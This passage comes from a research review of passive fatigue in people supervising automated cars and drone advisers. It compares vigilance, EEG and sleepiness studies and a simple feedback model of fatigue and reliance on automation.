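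A more basic limitation of both studies as evidence about passive fatigue is that everyone was steering. Matthews and Desmond also tired people by giving them too much to do, which is closer to active fatigue by Desmond and Hancock's definition. The results show that tired drivers can neglect an easy task, but not that an easy task made them tired.

### Forty minutes of watching for hazards

The strongest evidence for overload comes from people who only watched. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, put people in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. The drivers watched for vehicles stopped in dangerous positions at intersections, a hazard the car's automation could not detect, and pressed a button on the steering wheel when they saw one. The 22 young adults detected 30 percent fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according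 to the press release *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018).

They also reacted more slowly as the drive went on, and afterward they rated the task as demanding and distressing. Their workload ratings were typical of the laboratory tasks that Warm and colleagues had reviewed, whereas an easy task should have produced low ratings. But everyone did the same task, so the experiment couldn't show whether a harder version would have produced a steeper decline.

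Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton added that comparison in 2019, with 60 licensed drivers. The car held 60 miles an hour on a straight road in fog. Half of the drivers passed a stopped vehicle every two seconds, and half every four. For some drivers, the vehicles alternated between the left and right sides of the road, while for others the side was random. In every group, 5.33 percent of the vehicles stuck out dangerously into the lane, which made 64 hazards among 1,200 vehicles in the two-second version and 32 among 600 in the four-second version.

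Drivers detected a larger share of the hazards when vehicles came more slowly and when drivers could predict which side a hazard would appear on. Rice University, where DeLucia works, reported that accuracy fell by 7 to 21 percent over the 40 minutes, and that even in the first 10 minutes the best group detected only about 88 percent of the hazards. Most of the decline had happened by the second 10-minute period.

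Greenlee and colleagues concluded that the drivers were overloaded, but most of their evidence concerns the overall level of detection. People should miss more hazards in a harder task whether or not their attention is running out. Better evidence would be a gap between the harder and easier tasks that widened over time. Detection did fall most in the fast, unpredictable version and least in the slow, predictable one, as expected if attention was being depleted, but the difference between those declines was not statistically significant. With only 15 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

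The results also fit poorly with simple underload, which predicts the steepest decline in the slowest and most predictable version. But even that version was demanding. Averaged over all 60 drivers, the overall NASA-TLX rating was significantly above the scale's midpoint of 50, by 0.64 standard deviations, and mental demand was above it by 1.29. The experiment compared a hard task with a harder one, so it provides little evidence about what happens when people have almost nothing to do.

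Another problem for the comparison is that the drivers' workload ratings did not differ significantly among the four groups, even though some drivers had twice as many vehicles to inspect as others. According to effort regulation, people try harder when they notice that a task is harder. These drivers may not have noticed, perhaps because each experienced only one version.

### Missed because of depletion or because of lapses

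Greenlee and colleagues also found, using signal detection analysis, that the drivers became more cautious about pressing the button and less sensitive to hazards. They may have become more cautious partly because they had come to expect more hazards from the practice drive, where dangerous vehicles were about twice as common. But a change in expectations doesn't explain the fall in sensitivity, which supporters of depletion have traditionally treated as a sign that resources are running out.

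Occasional lapses of attention can produce the same result. Suppose an attentive driver detects 90 percent of hazards and wrongly reports 2 percent of harmless vehicles, which gives a sensitivity index d′ of about 3.3. If the driver's attention lapses for one vehicle in five, and the driver never presses the button during those lapses, hits fall to 72 percent and false alarms to 1.6 percent. d′ drops to about 2.7, even though the driver still recognizes hazards just as well when paying attention.

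Lapses like these could come from mind-wandering or withdrawn effort as well as from depletion. Hemmerich and colleagues describe studies that estimate lapses separately from sensitivity. One found that more lapses, lower sensitivity and greater caution all contributed to the vigilance decrement, but later ones found reliable contributions only from lapses and caution. The fall in sensitivity in the 2019 experiment is therefore weaker evidence for depletion than it first appears.

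The same researchers later compared automated with manual driving in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, Delucia and Newton, 2024). Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024) summarize the results in *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*. People watched for dangerously stopped vehicles while either driving or supervising the car. The manual drivers' detection did not change over time, while the supervisors made more false alarms and became worse at telling hazards from harmless vehicles.

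This result is hard to explain by depletion. The manual drivers had to steer and control their speed as well as watch for hazards, yet their performance held up better. A defender of depletion could reply that steering is so well practiced that it takes little effort, or that it draws on different resources from those used to inspect vehicles. Either reply may be correct. But if extra work is said to add no demand whenever it doesn't hurt performance, the prediction that demand worsens performance becomes much harder to test.

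Adding a small task to monitoring can also help. In *Boring but Demanding*, Mishler and Chen (2023) had 117 people watch a 45-minute video of an automated drive and press a key when an oncoming car crossed the center line. One group had no other task. A second group also answered eight spoken questions about simple facts, such as whether January is the first month of the year. A third group answered eight about the road, such as whether the speed limit was 55.

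People who answered the factual questions detected 98.0 percent of the hazards, compared with 94.5 percent in each of the other groups. Their miss rate was less than half that of the other groups (2.0 versus 5.5 percent). Overload theory predicts that extra questions should worsen detection. Simple underload theory predicts that both kinds of question should improve it, and that questions about the road should help more because they are more engaging.

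Mishler and Chen conclude that depletion and disengagement both contribute. They argue that the questions about the road made people more engaged but also used the visual attention needed to spot hazards, and that these effects canceled out. That is possible, but an explanation with two opposing effects of unknown size could fit almost any result. Eight questions in 45 minutes also add very little demand. They may have worked as short breaks from monitoring or as reminders to pay attention. If so, the result would fit the fading of goals at least as well as it fits underload.

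### Subtle hazards and obvious ones

People in Saxby and colleagues' automated car rated their workload low, while those in Greenlee and colleagues' automated car rated it high, partly because they had very different things to watch for. Saxby's participants waited for a red diamond to turn into an arrow, which never happened. In Greenlee's 2019 experiment, each stopped vehicle emerged from the fog and was visible for about a third of a second. In that time the driver had to judge whether it stuck out 38 centimeters into the lane, and the next vehicle appeared two or four seconds later.

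Searching for subtle hazards is hard because the driver has to inspect every harmless vehicle. A driver in the faster version made 1,200 of these judgments in 40 minutes, which nobody could do by glancing up occasionally. Waiting for an obvious signal takes far less effort, because the signal attracts attention by itself and the driver can ignore nearly everything else. The danger is that the driver stops being ready to act.

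Mishler and Chen's experiment gives some idea of how much subtlety matters. Their participants saw a car about every two seconds, and about 5 percent of the cars were hazards, much as in Greenlee's faster version. But the hazards were cars crossing the center line, which are easy to recognize, and people had five seconds to respond. Across all three groups, the hit rate fell by about 5 percent, from 98.7 percent in the first quarter of the drive to 93.8 percent in the last, compared with a 30 percent fall in detection of badly stopped vehicles in the 2018 experiment.

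The comparison is rough because the experiments differed in other ways. People get worse at watching for obvious hazards too, though the 5 percent fall looks small because they start from such a high level. Misses rose nearly fivefold, from 1.3 percent to 6.2 percent, and average response times increased from 1.03 to 1.11 seconds.

Supervising a reliable car on real roads probably involves more waiting than searching. The car in the on-road analysis that McWilliams and Ward cite needed its driver only once every few hours. Drivers in Greenlee's 2019 experiment met a dangerous vehicle every 38 or 75 seconds, which is 120 to 400 times as often. A real driver may still have to search in heavy traffic or fog, but few roads require a difficult judgment every two seconds for 40 minutes.

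The distinction between searching and waiting therefore explains why the workload ratings disagree so much. It explains the loss of engagement less well. Engagement fell sharply among the students waiting for the red diamond to change, but also among the drivers in Greenlee's faster version, who had far too much to do to be idle. A fall in engagement alone therefore can't show whether a supervisor had too much to do or too little. Distress is a better guide, because it rose in every version of Greenlee's task, while Saxby's automated group finished no more distressed than people who had driven normally.

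The upside-down U would allow for both underload and overload. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study that fits it, in which performance declined clearly under low and high mental load but held steady under moderate load, though they add that other research has not always reproduced this. Researchers could test whether the pattern holds for supervising a car by giving everyone the same automated drive with the same number of hazards, and varying only how obvious the hazards are and how many harmless vehicles people have to inspect.

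### The first five minutes

Depletion takes time, so it can't easily explain a loss of attention that begins almost as soon as the automation is switched on. Solís-Marcos and colleagues looked for such an early loss by recording electrical activity from the scalp. Twenty people with an average age of 27 each did six simulated drives of about five minutes, three in manual mode and three with partial automation. In each mode they drove at 70 km/h, at 120 km/h and at a speed they found comfortable. The car sometimes drifted slightly in its lane, and the experimenters told people that the automation was not fully reliable and that they should always monitor it.

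During every drive, people heard a tone each second and pressed a button when the tone was high, which happened 20 percent of the time. The researchers averaged the brain's responses to the high tones to get an event-related potential, and they focused on two parts of it. The N1 is a negative peak about 75 to 150 milliseconds after a tone and reflects early perception. The P3 is a positive peak at about 250 to 400 milliseconds, and researchers use its height as a sign of how much attention a person gives to working out what the sound means.

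The P3 was smaller during automated driving than during manual driving, while the N1 did not differ. People seemed to give less attention to both the tones and the driving when the car was automated. This is surprising because automation made the driving easier, and people rated the automated drives as less mentally demanding. If they had a fixed amount of attention, they should have had more left for the tones, and studies of other tasks have found larger responses to tones when the main task gets easier.

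The depletion theory doesn't predict this pattern. The researchers randomized the order of the drives and never put three automated drives in a row, so each person switched back and forth between the modes. A supply that had run down over time would not recover whenever someone took the wheel again. Sleepiness is also an unlikely cause, since people felt about equally sleepy in both modes.

Attention also declined with time. The P3 shrank steadily over the six drives, and people felt sleepier. Automation can't account for that trend, because the researchers had spread the automated and manual drives evenly over the session. The experiment found both an immediate difference between the modes and a slower decline that could reflect depletion, falling motivation or growing familiarity with the tones. People's responses to the tones got faster over the first four drives, so practice may have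 let them do the task with less attention.

The evidence for the immediate effect is limited. The published statistics for the P3 are inconsistent. An F value of 5.181 with 38 error degrees of freedom would give a partial eta squared of .12, but the paper reports .245, which would require 16 degrees of freedom, as if the analysis had included 17 people instead of 20. The difference would be statistically significant either way, but only narrowly. People also identified the tones equally well in both modes, with more than 98 percent correct, so the smaller brain response had no visible effect on their performance. The experiment included no emergency that could have shown whether it mattered for driving.

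Solís-Marcos and colleagues consider two explanations: the drivers' capacity had shrunk, as Young and Stanton proposed, or the drivers were putting in less effort. Their data can't separate the two, but paying people for fast responses during some of the automated drives could. If the P3 immediately returned to its level in manual driving, lack of effort would be the better explanation.

Eddine and colleagues had 27 people drive a simulator for about 10 minutes in manual mode and about 10 minutes with partial automation, passing billboards with the logos of well-known brands. People were more likely to look at the billboards during the automated drive, and in a surprise memory test afterward they were more likely to recognize the logos from it. They looked at fewer billboards toward the end of that drive, but their recognition did not suffer. These results are hard to explain by shrinking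 capacity alone.

The drivers seem to have shifted their attention from the empty highway to the more interesting billboards, even though the experimenters had told them to stay attentive to the driving. If automation had simply reduced their capacity, they should have had less attention for the billboards too. They may have attended less to the tones for the same reason that they attended less to the road, since listening to the tones was another dull assigned task. Withdrawn effort explains these two short experiments better than an exhausted or smaller supply of attention does, but neither experiment measured how quickly people would have responded to a van.

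## Telling passive fatigue from sleepiness and boredom

A driver who looks at billboards instead of an empty highway may be bored, and one whose eyelids are drooping may just need sleep. If passive fatigue is a separate state, it should differ from boredom and sleepiness in its cause, symptoms, time course and remedy, roughly as the table shows.

| State | Cause | Symptoms | Time course | Remedy |
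|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive fatigue | Long monitoring with little to do | Low energy, interest and concentration | Builds up while monitoring continues | More to do, or a rest from monitoring |
| Sleepiness | Hours awake and time of day | Drooping eyelids, nodding, falling asleep | Builds up over the day, whatever the task | Sleep |
| Boredom | A task with nothing engaging in it | Restlessness, a wish to do something else | Ends soon after the task does | A more interesting activity |

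A camera that detects drooping eyelids can catch a sleepy driver, but it may miss one who is wide awake and has stopped watching the road.

Researchers don't use the terms consistently. *Exploring the effect of driver drowsiness on takeover performance during automated driving*, a review of 29 studies, describes drowsiness that tends to increase with drive length and level of automation. Other researchers would call much of this drowsiness passive fatigue.

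### Sleepiness that was already there

According to a rival view, monotony only reveals sleepiness that people already had, rather than creating a new state. Steering keeps a slightly sleepy driver awake, and when the car takes over, the sleepiness shows. If this is right, automation should have little effect on well-rested people.

*Asleep at the automated wheel* (Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues, 2019) compared rested and sleep-deprived drivers. An earlier conference abstract, *Asleep behind the automated wheel*, gives the main figures. Half of the 60 participants had slept an average of 4 hours 52 minutes the night before, and the other half 7 hours 52 minutes. Within each half, some drove manually and others sat in a Level 3 car. Every five minutes, trained observers rated how tired each driver looked, from 0 (alert) to 8 (extremely tired).

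The ratings of the rested drivers in the automated car rose from 0.2 at the start to 3.3 after 35 minutes, and some of these drivers fell asleep. The rested manual drivers never averaged more than 1.5. The two kinds of driving produced very different ratings, although Kontotasios cited the experiment as evidence that 35 minutes of either tires people.

Sleep-deprived drivers got tired sooner. Half of those in the automated car looked at least moderately tired within 25 minutes, compared with about 40 minutes for those driving manually. The average ratings make the sleep-deprived manual drivers look more alert than they were, because the researchers ended the drive for anyone who became moderately tired.

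Automation therefore had a large effect even on people who had slept normally, which counts against the simplest version of unmasking. But a normal night's sleep doesn't remove all sleepiness. Some of the rested group came to the study between 3 and 5 p.m., and *Driving and tiredness* (Kaufmann, Frühwirth and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which people were more than twice as likely to fall asleep at 4 p.m. as at 10 a.m., although they felt no sleepier. Comparing the morning and afternoon drivers would be a better test of unmasking.

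The experiment has other limitations. *Tiredness and level 3*, a report by the German insurers' accident research group (UDV), says the sleep-deprived drivers came in the evening and saw a night scene, so the effect of lost sleep is mixed with those of darkness and the time of day. The researchers also told people in the automated car that they didn't have to monitor it constantly and gave them nothing else to do, so the experiment tested idleness more than supervision.

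The observers' scale mostly measured sleepiness. They looked for long eyelid closures, yawning, staring and nodding. A driver who had lost all interest in the road but sat upright and kept glancing around would have scored zero.

In a study by Kaufmann and colleagues, 50 people each took four drives of about 30 minutes, one for each combination of rested or tired and manual or automated. For the tired drives, people either came at bedtime after at least 16 hours awake or lost at least half of their usual sleep. Observers counted a person as asleep if their eyes stayed closed for two seconds or more.

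People fell asleep in 6 percent of the rested manual drives, 26 percent of the tired manual drives and 54 percent of the tired automated drives. For the rested automated drives, one table gives 24 percent, but it seems to leave out ten drives counted in the overall totals. Including them gives 9 out of 48, or 19 percent, which matches the "less than a fifth" in the paper's discussion.

Whether automation mattered more for tired people depends on the measure. Automation raised the share who fell asleep by 28 percentage points when people were tired and by 13 points when they were rested, as unmasking would suggest. But it multiplied the odds of falling asleep by about 3.3 when they were tired and 3.5 when they were rested, as expected if automation and lack of sleep acted independently. The 3.5 estimate is very imprecise, because only three people fell asleep in the rested manual drives.

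Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that automated driving may make people sleepy by boring them, or that people may let themselves get sleepy because they have no urgent reason to stay awake. The second explanation resembles unmasking, and it would apply especially in a simulator, where dozing off is safe. In a study on real highways, driver assistance increased signs of fatigue particularly at night, according to ANT Neuro, which made the study's EEG equipment.

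### Fifty minutes with nothing to do

A more recent experiment shows how hard it is to separate the two states. *The effect of prolonged conditionally automated driving on fatigue, physiological activity, and takeover performance* (Coyne, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared three conditions in a simulator: baseline manual driving, an automated drive with a memory task, and a 50-minute automated drive with no other task. It measured participants' self-rated fatigue and workload, their physiological responses, and how well they took over from the car.

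Fatigue was significantly higher after the 50 minutes than in either of the other conditions. Eighty percent of participants had signs of sleepiness, and almost half had to make an effort to stay awake. Their hearts beat more slowly and less regularly, they blinked more often, and a smaller share of their brain activity was in the relatively fast beta range.

Coyne and colleagues distinguish fatigue from drowsiness and attribute the fatigue to a failure of self-regulation, meaning that people failed to keep themselves alert. But their most striking result concerns sleepiness, since someone fighting to stay awake is sleepy by any ordinary definition, whether or not they are also passively fatigued. The comparison with a manual baseline also doesn't cleanly separate the effect of automation from the effect of spending 50 minutes in a simulator.

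To show that passive fatigue is separate from sleepiness, researchers would have to find people who are disengaged but not sleepy. Solís-Marcos and colleagues found some evidence of this early in a drive. People's brains responded less to tones during five-minute automated drives than during manual driving, though they felt about equally sleepy in both. People may disengage within minutes and become sleepy later, which would make the two states easier to separate after 5 minutes than after 50.

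Studies of when fatigue appears are compatible with this sequence but don't establish it. In *Effect of prolonged periods of conditionally automated driving* (2019), fatigue occurred mainly after 20 to 40 minutes, with differences among individuals. After an hour, people took over driving no worse in the fatigue condition than in the alert one. Coyne's doctoral thesis, *Merging psychology and technology* (2025), found that fatigue came in peaks with brief recoveries between them. Half an hour is too short for the need for sleep to grow much, but long enough for existing sleepiness to become noticeable. The peaks could come from attention drifting away and returning, or from a sleepy person repeatedly rousing themselves.

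Evidence about remedies is also mixed. *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle* cites an experiment in which people who had played a quiz game during automated driving braked sooner for a crashed car than people who had done a monotonous monitoring task, but they felt no less sleepy. That suggests the game relieved something other than sleepiness. In the paper's own 2023 experiment, however, a trivia game and phone conversations made people less tired without making them brake sooner.

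A remedy that works may not show which state a driver was in. Drivers in *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2025) found a conversational AI agent helpful for staying vigilant, but conversation can also keep a sleepy person awake. A clearer test would give some people a nap before an automated drive and others a reward for watching well during it. If passive fatigue is separate from sleepiness, the reward should restore engagement even without a nap, and the nap should do little for people who are already rested.

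### Brain waves, blinks and heartbeats

Physiological measures could in principle separate the states without relying on what people say. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers divide the signal into frequency bands and measure the strength, or power, of the waves in each. Alpha waves, at about 8 to 12 cycles per second, become stronger when people relax, close their eyes or get drowsy. Theta waves, at 4 to 8 cycles per second, become stronger with mental fatigue but also with workload in complex tasks.

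In *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2021) used alpha power to look for the onset of passive fatigue. They divided 48 people into four groups of 12. Each group drove for an hour, either manually or with automation, on a straight, bare highway or on varied roads. About once a minute, a picture appeared and the driver had to brake. The researchers held all the drives in the morning and asked people to sleep enough the night before, which makes it less likely that they were already sleepy when they started.

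At first, the automated and manual groups reacted equally fast. Between minutes 30 and 40, the automated groups reacted in 1.77 seconds on average and the manual groups in 1.41. Alpha power was also higher with automation in that period, but only on the monotonous highway. Automation alone was apparently not enough to raise it, which fits a general effect of monotony better than Desmond and Hancock's idea.

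Zhang and colleagues conclude that performance begins to decline at 40 minutes, but their data don't show such a clear starting point. The difference in reaction times nearly reached significance between 20 and 30 minutes, disappeared between 40 and 50, and returned in the last 10 minutes. Drivers pulled over every 10 minutes to fill in a questionnaire, which gave them regular breaks. The paper prints the same F and p values for all six comparisons of alpha power on the monotonous highway, including the four reported as insignificant, so readers can't check those results.

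People's ratings of their own fatigue rose during the hour but didn't differ significantly with automation or scenery. Zhang and colleagues still used alpha power to calculate a threshold for passive fatigue, labeling the monotonous automated drives "passive fatigue" and the monotonous manual drives "awake". The threshold therefore distinguishes two driving conditions, and would identify a mental state only if everyone in each condition had been in the same state.

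*Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025) compared partially automated and manual driving in the same 28 people, which removes differences between individuals. Each person did two one-hour simulated night drives and pressed a button whenever they saw a badly parked car. In the manual drive they steered against gusts of wind while the simulator held the speed at 80 km/h. They wore a standard 24-channel EEG cap and a small 10-channel system around one ear.

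Both systems recorded more alpha, beta and theta power during the automated drive. Eye closure was also about 2.6 times as high in the first 10 minutes and 3.2 times as high in the last 10. But people didn't rate themselves as significantly sleepier or less engaged after the automated drive than after the manual one. They detected the badly parked cars almost perfectly in both drives.

The timing suggests that much of the EEG difference between automated and manual driving was not accumulated fatigue. Alpha power recorded with the cap was 1.91 decibels (about 55 percent) higher in the automated drive. Averaged over both drives, it rose by only 1.33 decibels between the first and last 10 minutes. The gap between the drives didn't widen reliably over time, except in theta power recorded by the smaller system. Steering against gusts could suppress alpha waves from the first minute, and people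 produce more alpha waves when they keep their eyes closed more.

Agreement between two EEG systems is good evidence that the electrical difference was real, but it can't show what caused it. The same problem arises outside the simulator. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (Figalová, Bieg and colleagues, 2024) uses EEG recorded on a test track as evidence of both fatigue and underload.

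Heart and blink measures have similar limitations. Heart rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, tends to rise as the body relaxes. Coyne and colleagues found that it increased after 50 minutes of automated driving, but Scanlon and colleagues found a significant increase over time only in manual driving. Researchers also use it to look for lack of sleep. *Tracking Vigilance While Driving* tested whether it could distinguish rested drivers from the same people after 30 hours awake. People blink more when they are drowsy, but also when they have been doing a task for a long time.

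The results also depend on how researchers decide when someone is fatigued. *Beyond the time-on-task* found no effect of fatigue on blinks or heart activity when comparing early and late periods of a drive, but did find one when using each driver's EEG to identify periods of high and low fatigue. This may be because people tire at different times, but the second method also judges the other measures against EEG, which is itself ambiguous.

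### Separate origins in the brain

In *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, Chong and Baldwin (2021) propose that each kind of fatigue has its own biological origin. They trace passive fatigue to the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem structure that supplies the outer part of the brain with nearly all its norepinephrine, a chemical that helps regulate alertness.

The locus coeruleus fires at a steady background rate and also in short bursts when something relevant happens. At a moderate background rate, the bursts stand out and the person stays focused. If the rate is too high or too low, irrelevant things compete for attention. Chong and Baldwin suggest that other parts of the brain weigh the costs and benefits of continuing a task. When a driver gets little benefit from watching the road, the background rate changes and attention moves to something more rewarding,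 such as a daydream.

They attribute active fatigue instead to heavy use of the brain, which strengthens the connections between brain cells until this becomes a burden. Small regions of the brain then briefly enter a sleep-like state while the rest stays awake. Sleep-related fatigue comes from the body clock, which makes alertness rise and fall over the day.

These origins overlap more than the division into three suggests. The body clock affects alertness through the locus coeruleus, the same structure that is supposed to produce passive fatigue. Active fatigue involves a form of local sleep, and a main piece of evidence for this comes from people using a driving simulator while sleep-deprived. Even if the proposal is correct, the causes it describes act partly through the same system, so the resulting states could be hard to tell apart.

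Chong and Baldwin synthesized their proposal from earlier research and didn't test it. The most direct evidence they cite for passive fatigue is a 2015 experiment by Körber and colleagues, in which people's pupils shrank and their minds wandered more by the end of a period monitoring an automated car. Researchers use pupil size as an indirect sign of activity in the locus coeruleus, with smaller pupils indicating a lower background rate of activity. But Chong and Baldwin also say that this rate tends to be high when arousal is low, because the brain is looking for something better to do. If passive fatigue can involve either a high or a low rate, it is hard to disprove the theory by measuring pupil size.

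A stronger test would measure pupils in rested and sleep-deprived people during automated and manual drives, with the direction of each change predicted in advance. Pupils also respond to light, so the scenes would have to be equally bright.

### Who tires most easily

If passive fatigue were separate from the tiredness of ordinary driving, different people might be prone to each. *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle* tested this with the Driver Stress Inventory, a questionnaire about people's usual reactions to driving. One of its scales measures fatigue-proneness, the lasting tendency to become tired at the wheel.

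Fatigue-prone students tired slightly more than others during the simulated drive. With the other factors held constant, a student who scored one standard deviation higher on fatigue-proneness finished about 0.14 standard deviations more tired. Aggressive drivers also tired more than others, by a similar amount, perhaps because a slow, uneventful drive frustrated them. People who disliked driving were more tired before and after the drive, but their tiredness didn't increase more than other people's.

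Fatigue-proneness predicted tiredness about equally well whether people drove manually, only steered, or had full automation, which doesn't support the idea that some people are especially susceptible to passive fatigue. But the test was limited. The participants were students with an average age of 20, and one fatigue-proneness item asks whether they become "more drowsy or sleepy" after several hours of driving. A scale that mixes fatigue with sleepiness may not identify people who are prone to only one of them.

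Age and sex also didn't explain who got tired in Kaufmann and colleagues' experiment, which included 16 people aged 60 or over. Men and women showed the first signs of tiredness at about the same time, as did younger and older people. With 50 participants, the experiment could have missed modest differences.

### Boredom

Boredom overlaps with passive fatigue because task engagement includes interest. A driver who finds the road dull scores lower on engagement even with plenty of energy.

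Boredom differs from passive fatigue mainly in the desire to do something else, which a tired person may not have. During an automated drive, a bored driver might fidget, look for a phone or count billboards, while a passively fatigued driver will probably sit still and respond slowly. Either may stop watching the road, so a missed hazard isn't enough to tell the two states apart.

Chong and Baldwin's account of passive fatigue could easily describe boredom. In their account, the brain disengages from an unrewarding task and searches for a better one. They also describe the older underload theory in terms of boredom, with people letting their minds wander to raise their arousal. In both accounts, the problem does not start with low energy, and a daydreaming driver may be quite alert while attending to the daydream.

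Reporting the three parts of task engagement separately would help distinguish these states. If interest falls while energy stays the same, the driver is probably bored. If energy also falls, fatigue or sleepiness is more likely, though someone could be bored at first and tired later. Researchers would also need to ask people whether they wanted to be doing something else, because none of the three parts measures this.

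Another way to tell fatigue from boredom is to see how quickly people recover once they have something interesting to do. Boredom should lift almost immediately, whereas fatigue should last longer. Boredom may therefore be part of what Kontotasios's automated group reported as fatigue, since their ratings fell soon after the drive ended. Boredom is a less likely explanation for the late braking in Saxby and colleagues' experiment, because it would have had to continue after the automated drive ended. However, an empty road may not have been interesting enough to relieve it.

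## Whether fatigue and reliance on automation feed each other

A driver who stops watching the road, whether from fatigue, sleepiness or boredom, also checks the car less. According to the last part of the passive fatigue hypothesis, checking less leaves the driver with even less to do, so the loss of engagement reinforces itself. If that is right, a small loss early in a drive could become a large one. Otherwise, engagement should fall only as far as the automation itself lowers it.

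### A simple model of the loop

Some algebra shows how strong the feedback has to be before it matters. The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let x be the drop in a supervisor's engagement and y the drop in checking, both in standard deviations. Automation alone lowers engagement by x0, and each unit of lost checking lowers it by a further m units:

x = x0 + m·y

Each unit of lost engagement in turn lowers checking by k units:

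y = k·x

Putting the second equation into the first gives x = x0 + km·x. If km is below 1, x settles at

x = x0 ÷ (1 − km).

Suppose x0 is 1, k is 0.5 and m is 0.6. The first drop in engagement, of 1, lowers checking by 0.5, which lowers engagement by another 0.3. That lowers checking by a further 0.15, which lowers engagement by another 0.09. Each round is 30 percent as large as the one before, so the total loss of engagement approaches 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43. The feedback makes the loss 43 percent larger, but the supervisor does not become completely inattentive. The loss, x, grows without limit only if km is at least 1, and in practice it would stop growing once the person had stopped checking altogether.

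If either k or m is zero, there is no loop. When k is zero, tired people check as much as they did before. When m is zero, they may check much less, which is still dangerous, but checking less doesn't tire them further.

Either m or k could also be negative. If checking is hard work, as resource depletion theory holds, people who check less get some rest, so m is negative. With m at −0.6 and k still at 0.5, x settles at 1 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.77, so the feedback reduces the loss of engagement. The same happens if m is positive but k is negative because tired people compensate by checking more. Researchers therefore have to determine the direction of each effect before estimating its size.

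### Drivers who could switch the automation on

People can rely on automation by choosing to use it as well as by failing to check it. *Fatigue and Voluntary Utilization of Automation in Simulated Driving*, a 2012 paper by Catherine Neubauer and colleagues, provides the main evidence for a loop of this kind. Everyone in the experiment did a monotonous 35-minute drive. Some drove manually throughout, while others could switch on full automation. The automation ran for five minutes at a time, according to Matthews in *Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations*. In the last five minutes of the drive it was unavailable, and the drivers had to respond to an emergency.

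Drivers who were fatigued before they set off were more likely to use the automation. But drivers who had the option to use it ended up no less fatigued or stressed than those who didn't, and they were slower to start steering in the emergency.

The first of these results only partly fits the loop, because the drivers were already tired before they used the automation. The experiment shows that existing fatigue leads people to automate, but not that fatigue caused by automation leads them to automate more. Researchers could test that by automating the first 10 minutes for a randomly chosen half of the drivers, then letting everyone choose whether to use the automation.

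The evidence that using automation in turn increases fatigue is weaker. According to Matthews, 44 people in the optional group used the automation and 49 never did, and distress rose more among the users. But the users had chosen to use it and had begun the drive more tired, so the automation may not have caused the difference. Passive fatigue should also appear mainly as a loss of engagement rather than as distress. Perhaps people found it stressful to keep deciding whether to switch the automation on.

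The slower steering is better evidence in one respect, because it comes from comparing the whole optional group with the manual group, not people who made different choices. But more than half of the optional group never used the automation. If only the users were slower, the effect on them must have been about twice the group average. If the others were slower too, passive fatigue from automated driving can't explain their slowness. The researchers suggest that having the option may itself be distracting. Saxby's automated drivers were also the slowest to steer on average, though not significantly slower than those who had driven normally.

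Some people may be more vulnerable than others. *Individual differences and automation choice in simulated driving* (Neubauer, Matthews and colleagues, 2011), a conference paper, appears to report the same experiment. It found that fatigue-prone people reported more fatigue and stress, especially if they used the automation. That would make k or m larger for them than for most drivers. But the later experiment with 180 students, which assigned people to automation, found no such difference.

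### Drone supervisors who took less advice

In *The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance*, Wohleber, Calhoun and colleagues (2016) had 131 students supervise four simulated drones for two hours with the help of an automated adviser. The students accepted its advice less often as the session went on, the opposite of what we would expect if tired people leaned on automation more.

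The students mainly examined pictures from the drones. In an easier task, they counted the green diamonds among 19 to 26 colored shapes, and the adviser highlighted one of eight possible answers. In a harder one, the adviser marked tanks as enemies and recommended whether to authorize a strike. Friendly and enemy tanks differed only slightly in proportions and gun length. Sixty pictures of each kind arrived over the two hours, and each disappeared after 20 or 30 seconds if the student hadn't dealt with it. The adviser was right 60 percent of the time for half of the students and 86.7 percent of the time for the rest.

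The researchers kept the pace slow, at about two small jobs a minute, to produce passive fatigue. They succeeded by the usual measures. Task engagement fell by 1.31 standard deviations, distress didn't change, and the average workload rating was 35.8 out of 100. Matthews reports that eye tracking also showed fatigue during a two-hour run of this simulation.

Yet on the tank task, the students accepted the advice less and less often. At first they accepted it more often than its accuracy justified, and by the end less often. Acceptance fell with both the reliable and the unreliable adviser, but more steeply with the unreliable one. The diamond task showed no clear trend. On both tasks, the students' ratings of how engaged they were during the last 10 minutes of the session did not predict how often they had accepted advice during the second hour.

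Matthews describes a second drone experiment whose results agree with this. In its high-workload version, engagement correlated at only .04 and −.01 with how often people followed the advice on the two tasks. If about half of the 101 participants did that version, the true correlations could still be nearly .3 in either direction. A strong link between low engagement and accepting advice is therefore unlikely in this kind of work, though a weak one is possible.

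Students with the unreliable adviser judged tanks about as accurately after 45 minutes as at the start, then got worse for an hour. Between minutes 90 and 105, their accuracy was about two standard deviations below its starting level, but it recovered completely in the last 15 minutes. Accuracy also dipped and recovered among students with the reliable adviser, but the dip was shorter.

In most vigilance experiments, performance declines mainly in the first half hour. The researchers suggest that this undemanding work used up attention slowly, and that the students made a final effort because they could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes. If so, the students still had attention left after 105 minutes, and any loop between fatigue and reliance had not left them unable to recover. But each 15-minute period contained only seven to nine pictures of each kind,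 and the adviser's accuracy varied a little between periods. An unusually hard set of tank pictures could explain some of the dip.

The researchers had expected tired students to save effort by accepting more advice. They suggest this didn't happen because evaluating advice is an extra task, which a tired person can drop by ignoring the adviser and looking only at the picture. This saves effort in the short run but wastes useful help on the harder task. Matthews's slide on the same pattern has a question mark after "task-shedding".

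Another possible explanation is that students started out trusting the adviser too much, then learned from its mistakes to accept less of its advice. This fits the finding that acceptance fell more steeply among students with the unreliable adviser. It doesn't explain why students ended up accepting less advice than the adviser's accuracy justified, unless its mistakes made a stronger impression on them than its successes.

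### Accepting advice and checking it

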